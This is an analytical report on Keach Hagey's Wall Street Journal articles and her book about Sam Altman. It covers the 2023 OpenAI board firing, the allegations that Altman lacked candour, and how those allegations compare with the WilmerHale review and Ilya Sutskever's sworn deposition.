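# Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal reporting on Sam Altman and OpenAI, 2023–2025

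## The reporter, the company and the book that grew out of the coverage

Keach Hagey is a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Between March 2023 and October 2025 she wrote articles, usually with colleagues, about Sam Altman and the company he leads, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2025 she published a biography of him, *The Optimist*. Two questions recur in the articles and the book: whether Altman told his board of directors what it needed to know to supervise him, and whether his private investments conflicted with his duties at OpenAI.

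On November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He had his job back within five days. For a long time, the public knew the board's reasons mainly through reporters, including Hagey. Sworn accounts came later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### How OpenAI worked in 2023

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a research charity. Training large AI models cost more than donors were giving, so the charity later created a for-profit arm and capped the return its investors could earn. In 2023 the charity's board still controlled the arm, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. That mission is to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) that is safe and benefits everyone. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about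 $13 billion in return for a claim on future profits, but it had no vote on the board. The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive without an investor's consent.

Altman held no direct equity in the company. Fortune (2025) put his salary at $76,001 and his net worth at $1.9 billion, which he made in other companies. In an ordinary firm, the chief executive gets richer when the shareholders do, and the shareholders monitor the board. OpenAI had neither check. Its outside directors worked part-time and depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew, so a lack of candour on his part would undermine their oversight. Natasha Mascarenhas, writing in the technology publication The Information when Altman was 38,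 counted around 400 investments he held, some in start-ups that stood to gain from the AI boom.

### The reporter and her articles

Hagey covered the media business before she covered OpenAI. She interned at the Village Voice for the investigative reporter Wayne Barrett, and later covered media for Politico and for The National in Abu Dhabi. At the Journal, according to her biography on the podcast Keen On America, she covered television companies and led a team that won an award for its work on the power struggle inside Viacom. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), was about Sumner Redstone, the mogul who controlled Viacom and CBS. She was also on the team behind the Facebook Files, the Journal's 2021 series based on that company's internal documents. The series won a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award.

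Covering the fight over Viacom's board would have taught Hagey to look at who sits on a board and who can remove whom, and working on the Facebook Files would have taught her to compare what employees write in private with what executives say in public. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* summarises a podcast interview in which she explained Altman's firing by describing both "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and the episodes in which directors felt misled. In November 2023, her Journal colleagues Robert McMillan and Deepa Seetharaman had instead written about the firing in relation to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and many of whose members work on risks from AI. Both explanations can be true, but a reporter following one would interview different people and ask different questions than a reporter following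 the other.

The Journal's main articles in this line of coverage are these:

| Date | Title | Credit | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" | Berber Jin, Keach Hagey | Profile of Altman |
| November 2023 | "Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI" | Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman, Berber Jin | The firing and the return |
| December 2023 | "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets" | Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey, Berber Jin, Kate Linebaugh | How he lost the confidence of senior colleagues at three organisations and survived |
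| February 2024 | "Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips and AI" | The Wall Street Journal | Fundraising for chip factories |
| June 2024 | "The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich" | The Wall Street Journal | His private holdings |
| March 28, 2025 | "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI" | Keach Hagey | Excerpt from *The Optimist* |
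| October 28, 2025 | "OpenAI's Promise to Stay in California ..." | Keach Hagey, Berber Jin | The company's restructuring and its way to a stock-market listing |

The excerpt is the only piece Hagey wrote alone. Jin shares four of the bylines, and the two stories from 2024 count as the Journal's work rather than hers in particular. The Journal was not always first. Elizabeth Dwoskin and Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post wrote about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had run before OpenAI, on November 22, 2023, about a month before the "dodging bullets" article. Bloomberg's Edward Ludlow and Ashlee Vance reported on the chip fundraising that same month.

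The first article, the 2023 profile, introduced themes that the later coverage took up. Jin and Hagey described Altman as so wary of the profit motive in AI that he had taken no direct stake in OpenAI, yet he was running it at the front of a commercial race. He feared a reckless release of the technology, but his chatbot had pushed competitors to release theirs faster. Altman told Mascarenhas, more plainly, that he owned no shares because he did not need the money. Both reasons could be true, but only the first is a principle that a charity's directors might rely on.

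### What an unnamed source can support

Much of this reporting relies on sources the paper does not name. In usual newspaper practice, the reporter and generally an editor know who the source is, but they agree to withhold the name because the source could lose a job or break a contract by talking. Readers see the stock phrase "people familiar with the matter," which means more than one person with some access to the facts. Readers cannot tell from it whether those people were in the room or all heard the information from the same third party.

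The Journal's story about Altman's chip plans relied on one source for its best-known figure. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* (2024) reproduces the story's opening. The Journal cited "people familiar with the matter" for the general plan, in which Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project costing several trillion dollars. It cited only "one of the people" for the claim that the project "could require raising as much as" $5 trillion to $7 trillion. A day or so later, Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024) described a report that Altman "seeks to raise up to $7 trillion", without mentioning in that sentence that the figure came from a single source. The Information ran its own piece under the headline *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of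 Dollars For Chips*. The Journal's wording partly withstands that objection, though its headline was much less careful than its second paragraph.

*The Optimist* reports a private remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, to Helen Toner about how Altman got people to do what he wanted. The remark may have come from one of the two women, from someone in whom one of them confided, or from a written note. Even a perfect transcript would only be evidence of what Murati thought of Altman. Establishing what Altman did would require documents or other witnesses. The same is true of most of the quotations that make such accounts persuasive.

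### The News Corp deal

In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the Journal, licensed the content of its newspapers to OpenAI. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's technology. The paper includes a standing line in its coverage of OpenAI disclosing that News Corp has a content-licensing partnership with the company, but does not state the amount there.

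If the deal influenced the coverage, it would probably have made it kinder. The three 2023 articles came before the deal, so it cannot have affected them. The excerpt, the harshest item in the table, came ten months after it. That is decent evidence against heavy interference, but it can't rule out a lighter kind, since a story that an editor drops leaves no public record. The book was further removed from the deal because Hagey took *The Optimist* to W. W. Norton, which is outside News Corp, although News Corp's HarperCollins had published *The King of Content*.

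### From profile to biography

The biography grew out of the 2023 profile, and Altman did not want it at first. He objected to "the warping of history" that comes from crediting one person with a company's work, as Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* quotes him, and he thought a book about him "a decade or two premature". He later agreed to interviews. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* describes the book as "what could be called the authorised version", because Hagey had access to Altman, his family and his friends. "Authorised" suggests more control than the review describes, which also says the book is no hagiography.

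The British publisher's page for Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) cites "more than two hundred interviews", while the longer description on OPEX Society's page gives more than 250, including interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders and colleagues. The two figures are compatible, but neither shows how many of those people were inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2023, which is bound to be a much smaller number.

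When Hagey pressed Altman on how a company that had set out to avoid an AI arms race came to be in one, he "mostly equivocated", according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*. On the podcast she called him a "fantastic salesman" and said he was great fun to talk to.

The book adds to the articles mostly by covering the years before OpenAI. At Loopt, the location-sharing start-up that Altman ran in his twenties, senior managers complained to the board that he sometimes said untrue things, and a dozen senior people later asked for him to be replaced, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Hagey describes partners at Y Combinator who worried about how he used the firm's equity and name to attract people to OpenAI. Jessica Livingston, a founder of the firm, was hurt to learn how much time he was giving to OpenAI. The Economist writes that Livingston fired him. Her husband and co-founder,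 Paul Graham, has publicly rejected the word "fired", saying that they asked Altman to choose between the two jobs.

Transformer emphasizes how closely these episodes resemble the events of 2023. But a biographer who knows that a board later fired her subject for a lack of candour is likely to notice earlier complaints about his candour, and has less reason to look for colleagues who had none. The Loopt complaints still have some value as evidence, because the managers made them at the time to a board that could act on them. They show that the accusation predates OpenAI, but not whether it was fair, and Loopt's directors kept Altman.

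The book's main change to the usual story of the firing is that Murati and Sutskever, two of Altman's own senior executives, started the process. Many people had assumed that the independent directors did.

### How readers received it

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave *The Optimist* a star, which it awards to books of special merit, and Publishers Weekly thought it set a high bar for later biographers. Tim Wu in The New York Times called it "excellent and deeply reported". Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker, in a review extracted on Book Marks, found it compelling but "more conventional" than its rival.

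A rival book, *Empire of AI*, came out on the same day as Hagey's. Its author, Karen Hao, was a journalist who had covered OpenAI critically since 2020. Altman did not give Hao an interview (Spokane Public Radio, *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI*, 2025). Shortly before publication, he posted that several books about him were coming and that he and OpenAI had taken part in two, whose writers were at least trying to get things right. Hagey's was one of the two. Hao told Big Think that because there were only three such books, Altman was in effect telling people not to read hers.

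The two books largely agree, even though Hagey had Altman's help and Hao had his disapproval. Shakeel Hashim, who preferred Hagey's book, wrote in Transformer that Hao's corroborated virtually everything in it, often with more detail. Altman's cooperation evidently did not lead Hagey to report a different set of facts. The agreement is weaker evidence that those facts are correct, because very few people took part in the decisive conversations of 2023 and both writers very likely drew on some of the same people.

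The books differ in their judgements. Hao argues that OpenAI betrayed its mission and compares the AI companies to colonial empires, a comparison that both reviews reject. Hagey is more forgiving. The Economist says that she explains away some of Altman's conduct as a dislike of conflict. Transformer thinks she is too quick to give him the last word on the exit agreements, in which OpenAI threatened the equity of departing staff who criticised it. Both complaints are reasonable and concern the parts of the book where access would be most likely to do harm.

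Two reviewers were less impressed with the book. Ian Haworth, in the Washington Free Beacon, thought the research was excellent but the book was an extension of a newspaper profile, rushed out while its subject was fashionable. He agreed with Altman that it was too soon for the book. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was bored. In *On Sam Altman* (2025), he found Altman "an opaque and distant character throughout", learned nothing about why Altman had stopped speaking of AI as a danger to human survival, and saw very little that was new to anyone who had followed the field.

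Haggstrom has a point about novelty. Dan Primack of Axios had reported in February 2024 that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and The New York Times had reported that March that Murati took concerns about Altman to the board. Neither gave a connected account, as Hagey did, of the order in which people approached one another and what they handed over. Ronan Farrow, an investigative reporter who went over the same ground, praised both Hagey and Hao in a 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, but said that a definitive understanding had still been missing after their work.

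## What the articles said Altman kept from his board

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. Time's *CEO of the Year 2023* (Naina Bajekal and Billy Perrigo, 2023) and the Wall Street Journal podcast series *Artificial* (Hagey and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the days between.

| Date in 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | At noon, on a video call with every director except Brockman, Sutskever tells Altman that he is out. Microsoft hears a few minutes before the public does. The board makes Murati interim chief executive and takes away Brockman's seat, and Brockman quits. |
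| Saturday, November 18 | Directors contact Altman. He understands this as a request to come back. People close to the board describe it as a talk about how to steady the company. |
| Sunday, November 19 | Murati and other executives press for his return. The board replaces her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. |
| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who follows them. Sutskever says he regrets his part. Nearly all of the 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave. |
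| Tuesday, November 21, to Wednesday, November 22 | Late in the evening in California, OpenAI announces Altman's return as chief executive, without his board seat. Toner and McCauley leave the board, D'Angelo stays, and the parties agree on an independent review. |

OpenAI made Altman's return official on November 29 (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). The employees' letter is weak evidence on whether the board's accusation was true, because most signers had not heard the board's examples and many had money at stake. The firing had stalled a sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

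### The first accounts and the talk of a coup

The directors gave the public no example of what Altman had concealed. Hagey said on the podcast that when employees asked at a staff meeting whether they would ever find out what he had done, Sutskever told them no. She thought the silence was a mistake "regardless of whether they had the goods or not".

Others offered their own explanations. By Saturday evening, the headline of Oreskovic's (2023) *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* included the phrase "boardroom coup". Fortune (2023) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to staff the same day that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices. Musk later guessed that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous.

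The Journal's November coverage then made an ideological motive look more likely. It reported that when executives warned the directors that the company might collapse, Toner replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". Taken alone, the remark makes her seem indifferent to whether OpenAI survived, which was useful to her opponents. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarises an interview she gave the Journal that December, in which she explained the context. An OpenAI lawyer had told her that if she did not resign and the company fell, she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of a director. The remark is a fairly sound reply to that argument, because the directors answered for a charity's mission, and a charity can in principle serve its mission while a company it owns fails.

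In a passage that commentators quoted at the time, the Journal also described a discussion among OpenAI's leaders in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. Two days before the firing, the leaders were worrying that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A jury had just convicted the movement's best-known adherent, the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning its distance from effective altruism.

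Together, the two details suggested that the company was trying to distance itself from a movement that had taken control of its board. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner denied this, writing that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". According to Time, as rumours about the firing spread, the board said that neither product safety nor the pace of research was in dispute.

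The Slack exchange is poor support for Khosla's view. It shows executives, rather than directors, treating effective altruism as a problem, which could explain why Altman's side wanted Toner gone but not why the board fired Altman. The exchange also came too late to have started the process. "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets", the Journal's December article, reported that Sutskever had recommended the firing to fellow directors in early October, more than a month earlier.

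### What a lack of candour can mean

A chief executive is candid with his board when he tells the directors what they need to know to supervise him. He can fail by telling them something false or by leaving out something they need. He can also play colleagues against each other by giving them incompatible accounts or promises so that none of them knows all the facts.

These failures need different kinds of proof. A document can often settle whether a statement was false, but not whether the speaker knew it. An omission matters only if the directors needed the fact and the chief executive had reason to think so. To show that he set people against each other, an accuser needs evidence of his intentions, because many ordinary managers tell two people what each would like to hear. Two of Time's sources said Altman had heard more than once that he pretended to share people's views. That is a different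 fault from concealing a plan, though both can harm a board.

By January 2024 the Journal had the outline of the board's case. Seetharaman compared the directors' grievances to paper cuts, none of them fatal. Sutskever had given the independent directors a list of about 20 incidents in which he believed Altman had misled executives, but the reporters said they did not know exactly what was on it. The excerpt gave details more than a year later. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had followed the affair since 2023, summarized it in *OpenAI #12*. So did the newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* and Noor Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The four summaries agree on most of the excerpt's claims and differ on a few.

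### Statements that were allegedly false

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed products for safety before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one.

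Toner had already made this charge in general terms. In May 2024 she told the TED AI Show podcast that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, as Fortune (2024) reported. The excerpt added the number of enhancements and the name of the model. These details make the claim much easier to check, since the panel's records should show what it had approved by the date of the board meeting. The records would not show what Altman believed. He could have misremembered, or thought that an unfinished review was complete. Still, he was speaking to the directors about safety, the subject on which they most needed accurate information.

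The second claim about safety review involves GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing. Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the product did not need to go before the panel. According to Mowshowitz, the company's top lawyer denied saying this. Al-Sibai adds that Altman made the claim on Slack and that Murati later gave the board a screenshot. In The Decoder's summary, Altman misinformed the board itself during this launch, but in the two more detailed accounts, he misinformed Murati.

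A false assurance to an executive could have kept a product from the panel the board relied on, but it is not a lie to the board. The assurance may also have been innocent, since the top lawyer could speak only for himself and someone else in the legal department could have given the advice. Mowshowitz thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" and objects only to the misreported legal advice. In her May 2024 interview, Toner had said that two executives showed the board screenshots of Altman lying and manipulating people, according to Gizmodo (2024). The excerpt added new detail by describing what one of the screenshots contained.

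The best-known alleged falsehood had already been reported by 2025. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published an academic paper that praised the caution of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and criticised how OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman wanted Toner off the board. Hagey reports that he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, but that McCauley had never said so. According to Mowshowitz, Hagey calls this the most egregious of the lies.

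The New Yorker reported at the start of December 2023 that Altman had misrepresented directors to one another on this question. Within days, Time cited two sources who said Altman had told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately, "which was not true", but it named neither director. The Washington Post published a version two days after Time, and The New York Times identified the second director as McCauley that same month. The Journal's podcast told the story in January 2024 without naming her. The excerpt seems to have added that Sutskever was the director Altman told. This matters because the independent directors needed his vote as their fourth.

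Transformer pointed out in May 2024 that Toner's public account of these lies matched what the Times and the Journal had already printed. The match is weaker corroboration than it seems, because Toner was one of the few people who could have told the reporters. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

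Mowshowitz thinks this episode was enough to require Altman's dismissal, but the directors seem to have given it less weight. Time's sources said it did not prompt the decision, and Toner said the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" when it happened (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### Facts that the directors did not get

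According to the excerpt, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety panel's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft ran such a test without the panel's consent. The excerpt added the claim that Altman had not told the board. Mowshowitz identifies the Indian product with "Sydney", the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. None of the other three summaries does, so the link may be his own. Microsoft skipped the review, so the case against Altman depends on when he learned of it, and none of the four summaries gives that date.

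The excerpt also repeats that Altman launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner had made this public ten months earlier, saying "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." It is probably the most quoted complaint, and one of the weaker ones. Altman told Time that he had approved the launch with a single Slack message, and a colleague described it to the head of sales as a "low-key research preview". If nobody at OpenAI expected the launch to matter much, the omission looks more like a habit of not thinking about the board than concealment, though a board has reason to object to that habit too. Toner's other example from that interview, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, is harder to explain by haste.

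Murati complained that after she raised problems with Altman directly, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she told him she would not share her feedback with the board. If her account is right, Altman was closing off one way for the directors to learn about them.

Parts of this had appeared before. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that employees feared retaliation from Altman, and that one had found him hostile after giving him critical feedback. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (The Decoder, 2024) says the New York Times story of March 2024 about Murati's concerns also mentioned a private memo in which she questioned Altman's leadership. The human-resources detail was new. A chief executive who receives a written complaint from a subordinate may simply want a witness in the room, and only Murati's account of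 how the practice ended makes it look like pressure.

### Rival promises

The Journal's strongest claim to being first was its reporting on Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki. In the December 2023 article, Hagey and her colleagues reported that Sutskever was upset because Altman had made Pachocki, another researcher, director of research. On the podcast, Seetharaman explained that Altman had told Sutskever he would set the direction of research, then gave someone else a job that implied the same authority. Sutskever told other directors that Altman had long promised the same responsibilities or resources to two people at once. Altman has described his way of running OpenAI as "dynamic", with temporary leadership roles and sudden shifts of computing power between teams.

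The excerpt also said that Altman had promised the role to both men and that OpenAI lost months of work to the confusion. Mowshowitz's summary says Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman at this point, while Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever had waited years for the right moment. These accounts can't both be exactly right, and the difference matters for judging Sutskever's motives. He is a less impartial witness if he turned on Altman after losing influence to a colleague than if his doubts were much older.

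Other executives had similar complaints. The Washington Post reported on December 8, 2023, that a small number of senior leaders had told the board that Altman was psychologically abusive, pitted employees against each other and caused delays (quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*). Time had reported two days earlier, in milder terms, that senior leaders had brought the board concerns about his behaviour. Hagey's excerpt named the executives in one such case, saying that Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed.

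Most of this would be bad management even if Altman had been fully open with his directors. It bears on candour because, according to one of Time's sources, Altman had a way of "keeping the picture somewhat fragmented", so that directors could not tell where others stood. But the same source conceded that such behaviour is, up to a point, normal in business.

### Why the directors would not explain

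Time reported in December 2023 that legal and confidentiality reasons kept the board from giving examples. The excerpt gave a new, more specific reason. Much of the directors' information had come from Murati, and they kept quiet largely to protect her. They were also counting on her support. Time had already reported that senior leaders had brought complaints to the board, and that this was partly why the board misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI.

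The new explanation accounts for the terse public statement, but not for what the directors did in private. Murati had supplied a good part of their reasons for firing Altman, yet they refused to disclose those reasons to her, even as they asked her to take over. Mowshowitz points out that they could have told her. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

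A year before the excerpt appeared, Murati had denied any leading role in Altman's firing. After the Times story of March 2024, she described it as "the previous board's efforts to scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) cited that statement when she resigned. She said that the board had asked for her feedback, that she had told it what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought the firing. The Decoder's article on the excerpt concluded that Hagey's reporting contradicted her.

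The excerpt, as Al-Sibai summarizes it, only partly contradicts Murati's account. It says Toner approached Murati because Sutskever had suggested it, which agrees with Murati's claim that the board came to her. Handing over screenshots goes well beyond giving feedback, but a person can document a boss's faults without wanting the board to fire him. By the time the excerpt appeared, Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies. Mowshowitz suspects that Murati was one of Hagey's sources, though he says he has no private knowledge of it. If he is right, one of Hagey's sources was both a main accuser of Altman and, by then, his competitor.

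### Whether the cause was safety or conduct

The excerpt opens at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, where Peter Thiel, an investor and friend of Altman, warned him about effective altruism inside OpenAI. Thiel said Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had "programmed half the people in your company", but Altman dismissed the warning.

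Mowshowitz admires the article but thinks this opening is misleading. He accepts that the dinner took place, but he objects that nothing Thiel described caused the firing, and that a reader who stops early will believe the coup story that the rest of the piece refutes. The Decoder read the same excerpt and came to a similar conclusion, that it "adds weight to earlier reports that AI safety concerns were central". Mowshowitz considers the dinner relevant only in that fears like Thiel's may have led Altman's side to move against Toner.

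The incidents favour Mowshowitz's explanation, because each is a complaint about how Altman treated people or what he told them, not a disagreement over whether to release a product. Toner has given the same explanation since 2023. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she described, under oath, a "pattern of behavior" on "honesty and candor".

Mowshowitz goes too far, though, when he writes that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying. Directors can report events honestly and still misjudge what those events require. They could have removed Altman from the board and kept him in his job, or used their majority to add new directors. Ron Conway, an investor and a mentor of Altman, told Time that the offences were "not even close to fireable". Conway had heard Altman's side, and the board had not published its own. Mowshowitz had also reached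 his conclusion in 2023, so he read the excerpt looking for confirmation.

Hagey draws the line less sharply than he does. The summary of her interview on Keen On America attributes the firing to tension between a safety-minded faction and Altman's commercial approach, and adds that the board believed it saw "a pattern of deliberate deception". These are mostly the programme's words, so they may simplify her view. But there is a good case that safety played some part. The claims about the GPT-4 enhancements, the Indian test and GPT-4 Turbo all concern whether a product went through safety review, and directors who cared less about AI risk might have overlooked the incidents. Concern about risk probably also affected the long argument over who should fill the three board seats vacated in 2023, since a candidate's views on it would have mattered to both camps. Still, the reported incidents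 fall well short of supporting Thiel's picture of a company controlled by believers.

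## How the account of the firing stands against inquiries and sworn testimony

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return, to review the firing. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, and Larry Summers, a director, had interviewed several firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed fired would have been awkward for them.

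### The law firm's review and the securities inquiry

WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. The firm concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That counts against theories that the board had a hidden motive, but it doesn't establish that the charge was true. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but too quickly to make a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

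The summary gives no example of anything Altman said or withheld. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that it did not explain where the "loss of trust" had come from. Toner and McCauley were blunter in a joint statement, reprinted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), which said they had told the investigators that nobody should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

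According to the summary, concern about "product safety or security" did not lead to the firing. The old board had said the same in 2023. A fuller account would show whether the lawyers looked into the excerpt's incidents involving safety review.

There may be no fuller written account of the lawyers' findings. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. Two years later, The New Yorker reported that they had delivered their findings in oral briefings, according to a news story reposted on a campaign website (Czarnik for Senate, 2026). OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings and a summary but no report. If the lawyers wrote nothing down, a later director or regulator would have to ask the people who were briefed what the lawyers found about a particular incident.

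The Journal had meanwhile reported on a second inquiry, again citing people familiar with the matter. It said on February 28, 2024, that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining Altman's internal communications to find out whether anyone had misled OpenAI's investors. The SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* reports that the SEC also wanted records from current and former directors, and that the inquiry had not been reported before.

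A subpoena for documents is little evidence of what a regulator will find in them. WilmerHale concluded that the firing did not arise from statements to investors, but this also leaves open whether investors were misled, since that could have happened without the directors knowing or caring.

### Sutskever's deposition

On October 1, 2025, lawyers in Musk's suit questioned Sutskever under oath in San Francisco. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, showed him his own memo as Exhibit 19 and Hagey's excerpt as Exhibit 20. Sutskever said he was not familiar with the article. He later told Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had not spoken to Hagey for it and did not know who had.

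In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed most of what the excerpt said about the memo. The 52-page document accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. An independent director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for screenshots, and most or all of those he used came from Murati. The remedy he had in mind was "Termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors disappear. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of the excerpt, says he sent self-destructing files to Toner, but in the deposition he agreed that the memo went to all three independent directors.

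Sutskever was not Hagey's source, so his testimony is a separate confirmation of her account. But someone may have shown Hagey the memo. In that case, the deposition proves that she described it correctly, but not that what Sutskever wrote in it was true.

Eddy also read Sutskever two sentences about his state of mind. The excerpt said he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever confirmed this, saying that he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam" and that he had been considering the removal for at least a year. His doubts therefore began around the launch of ChatGPT or earlier, which fits Al-Sibai's version of the excerpt better than Mowshowitz's, in which Sutskever turned on Altman over the promises to Pachocki. His testimony also means he wanted Altman gone well before he assembled the evidence.

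The other sentence was wrong by Sutskever's account. Hagey wrote that he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer" at the news, but he said he had expected no strong feelings either way. The error is small, but it shows the risk of describing the thoughts of someone who had not spoken to her.

### What the deposition complicates

According to the excerpt, Altman tried to push Toner out by falsely telling Sutskever that McCauley wanted her gone. Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper strange and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point expressed support for it. The alleged lie may have persuaded him for a while, or he may already have agreed with Altman about Toner, which would have given Altman less reason to invent an ally. Neither possibility makes the statement about McCauley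 true, but Altman appears to have had more support for removing Toner than summaries of the excerpt suggest.

Sutskever, who had himself voted for the firing, also said the process had been "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". WilmerHale had criticised the directors' haste too.

Sutskever also described an episode relevant to the old suspicion of an ideological takeover. On Saturday, the day after the firing, he said, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more receptive, especially Toner. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. Because the talks came after the firing, they don't establish why the board acted, but they do suggest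 that the directors were less attached to OpenAI as a separate company than its staff were.

When Sutskever testified at the trial, he still held a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had reasons to go easy on Altman, which gives some extra weight to the charges he stood by. But he now runs a rival company, which could bias him against Altman.

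### The claim about GPT-4 Turbo

The excerpt's story about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo is the easiest to trace from person to person. Only Altman and Jason Kwon, who headed OpenAI's legal department, know first-hand what Kwon told Altman about the Deployment Safety Board. Altman then told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need the panel's review. Murati checked with Kwon and found that his position and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

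Murati gave Sutskever screenshots, which he put in the memo under a heading that already described the episode as lying. When Eddy questioned him, he said he had not spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. She asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, and he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." At the time, he had thought he knew because of what Murati told him.

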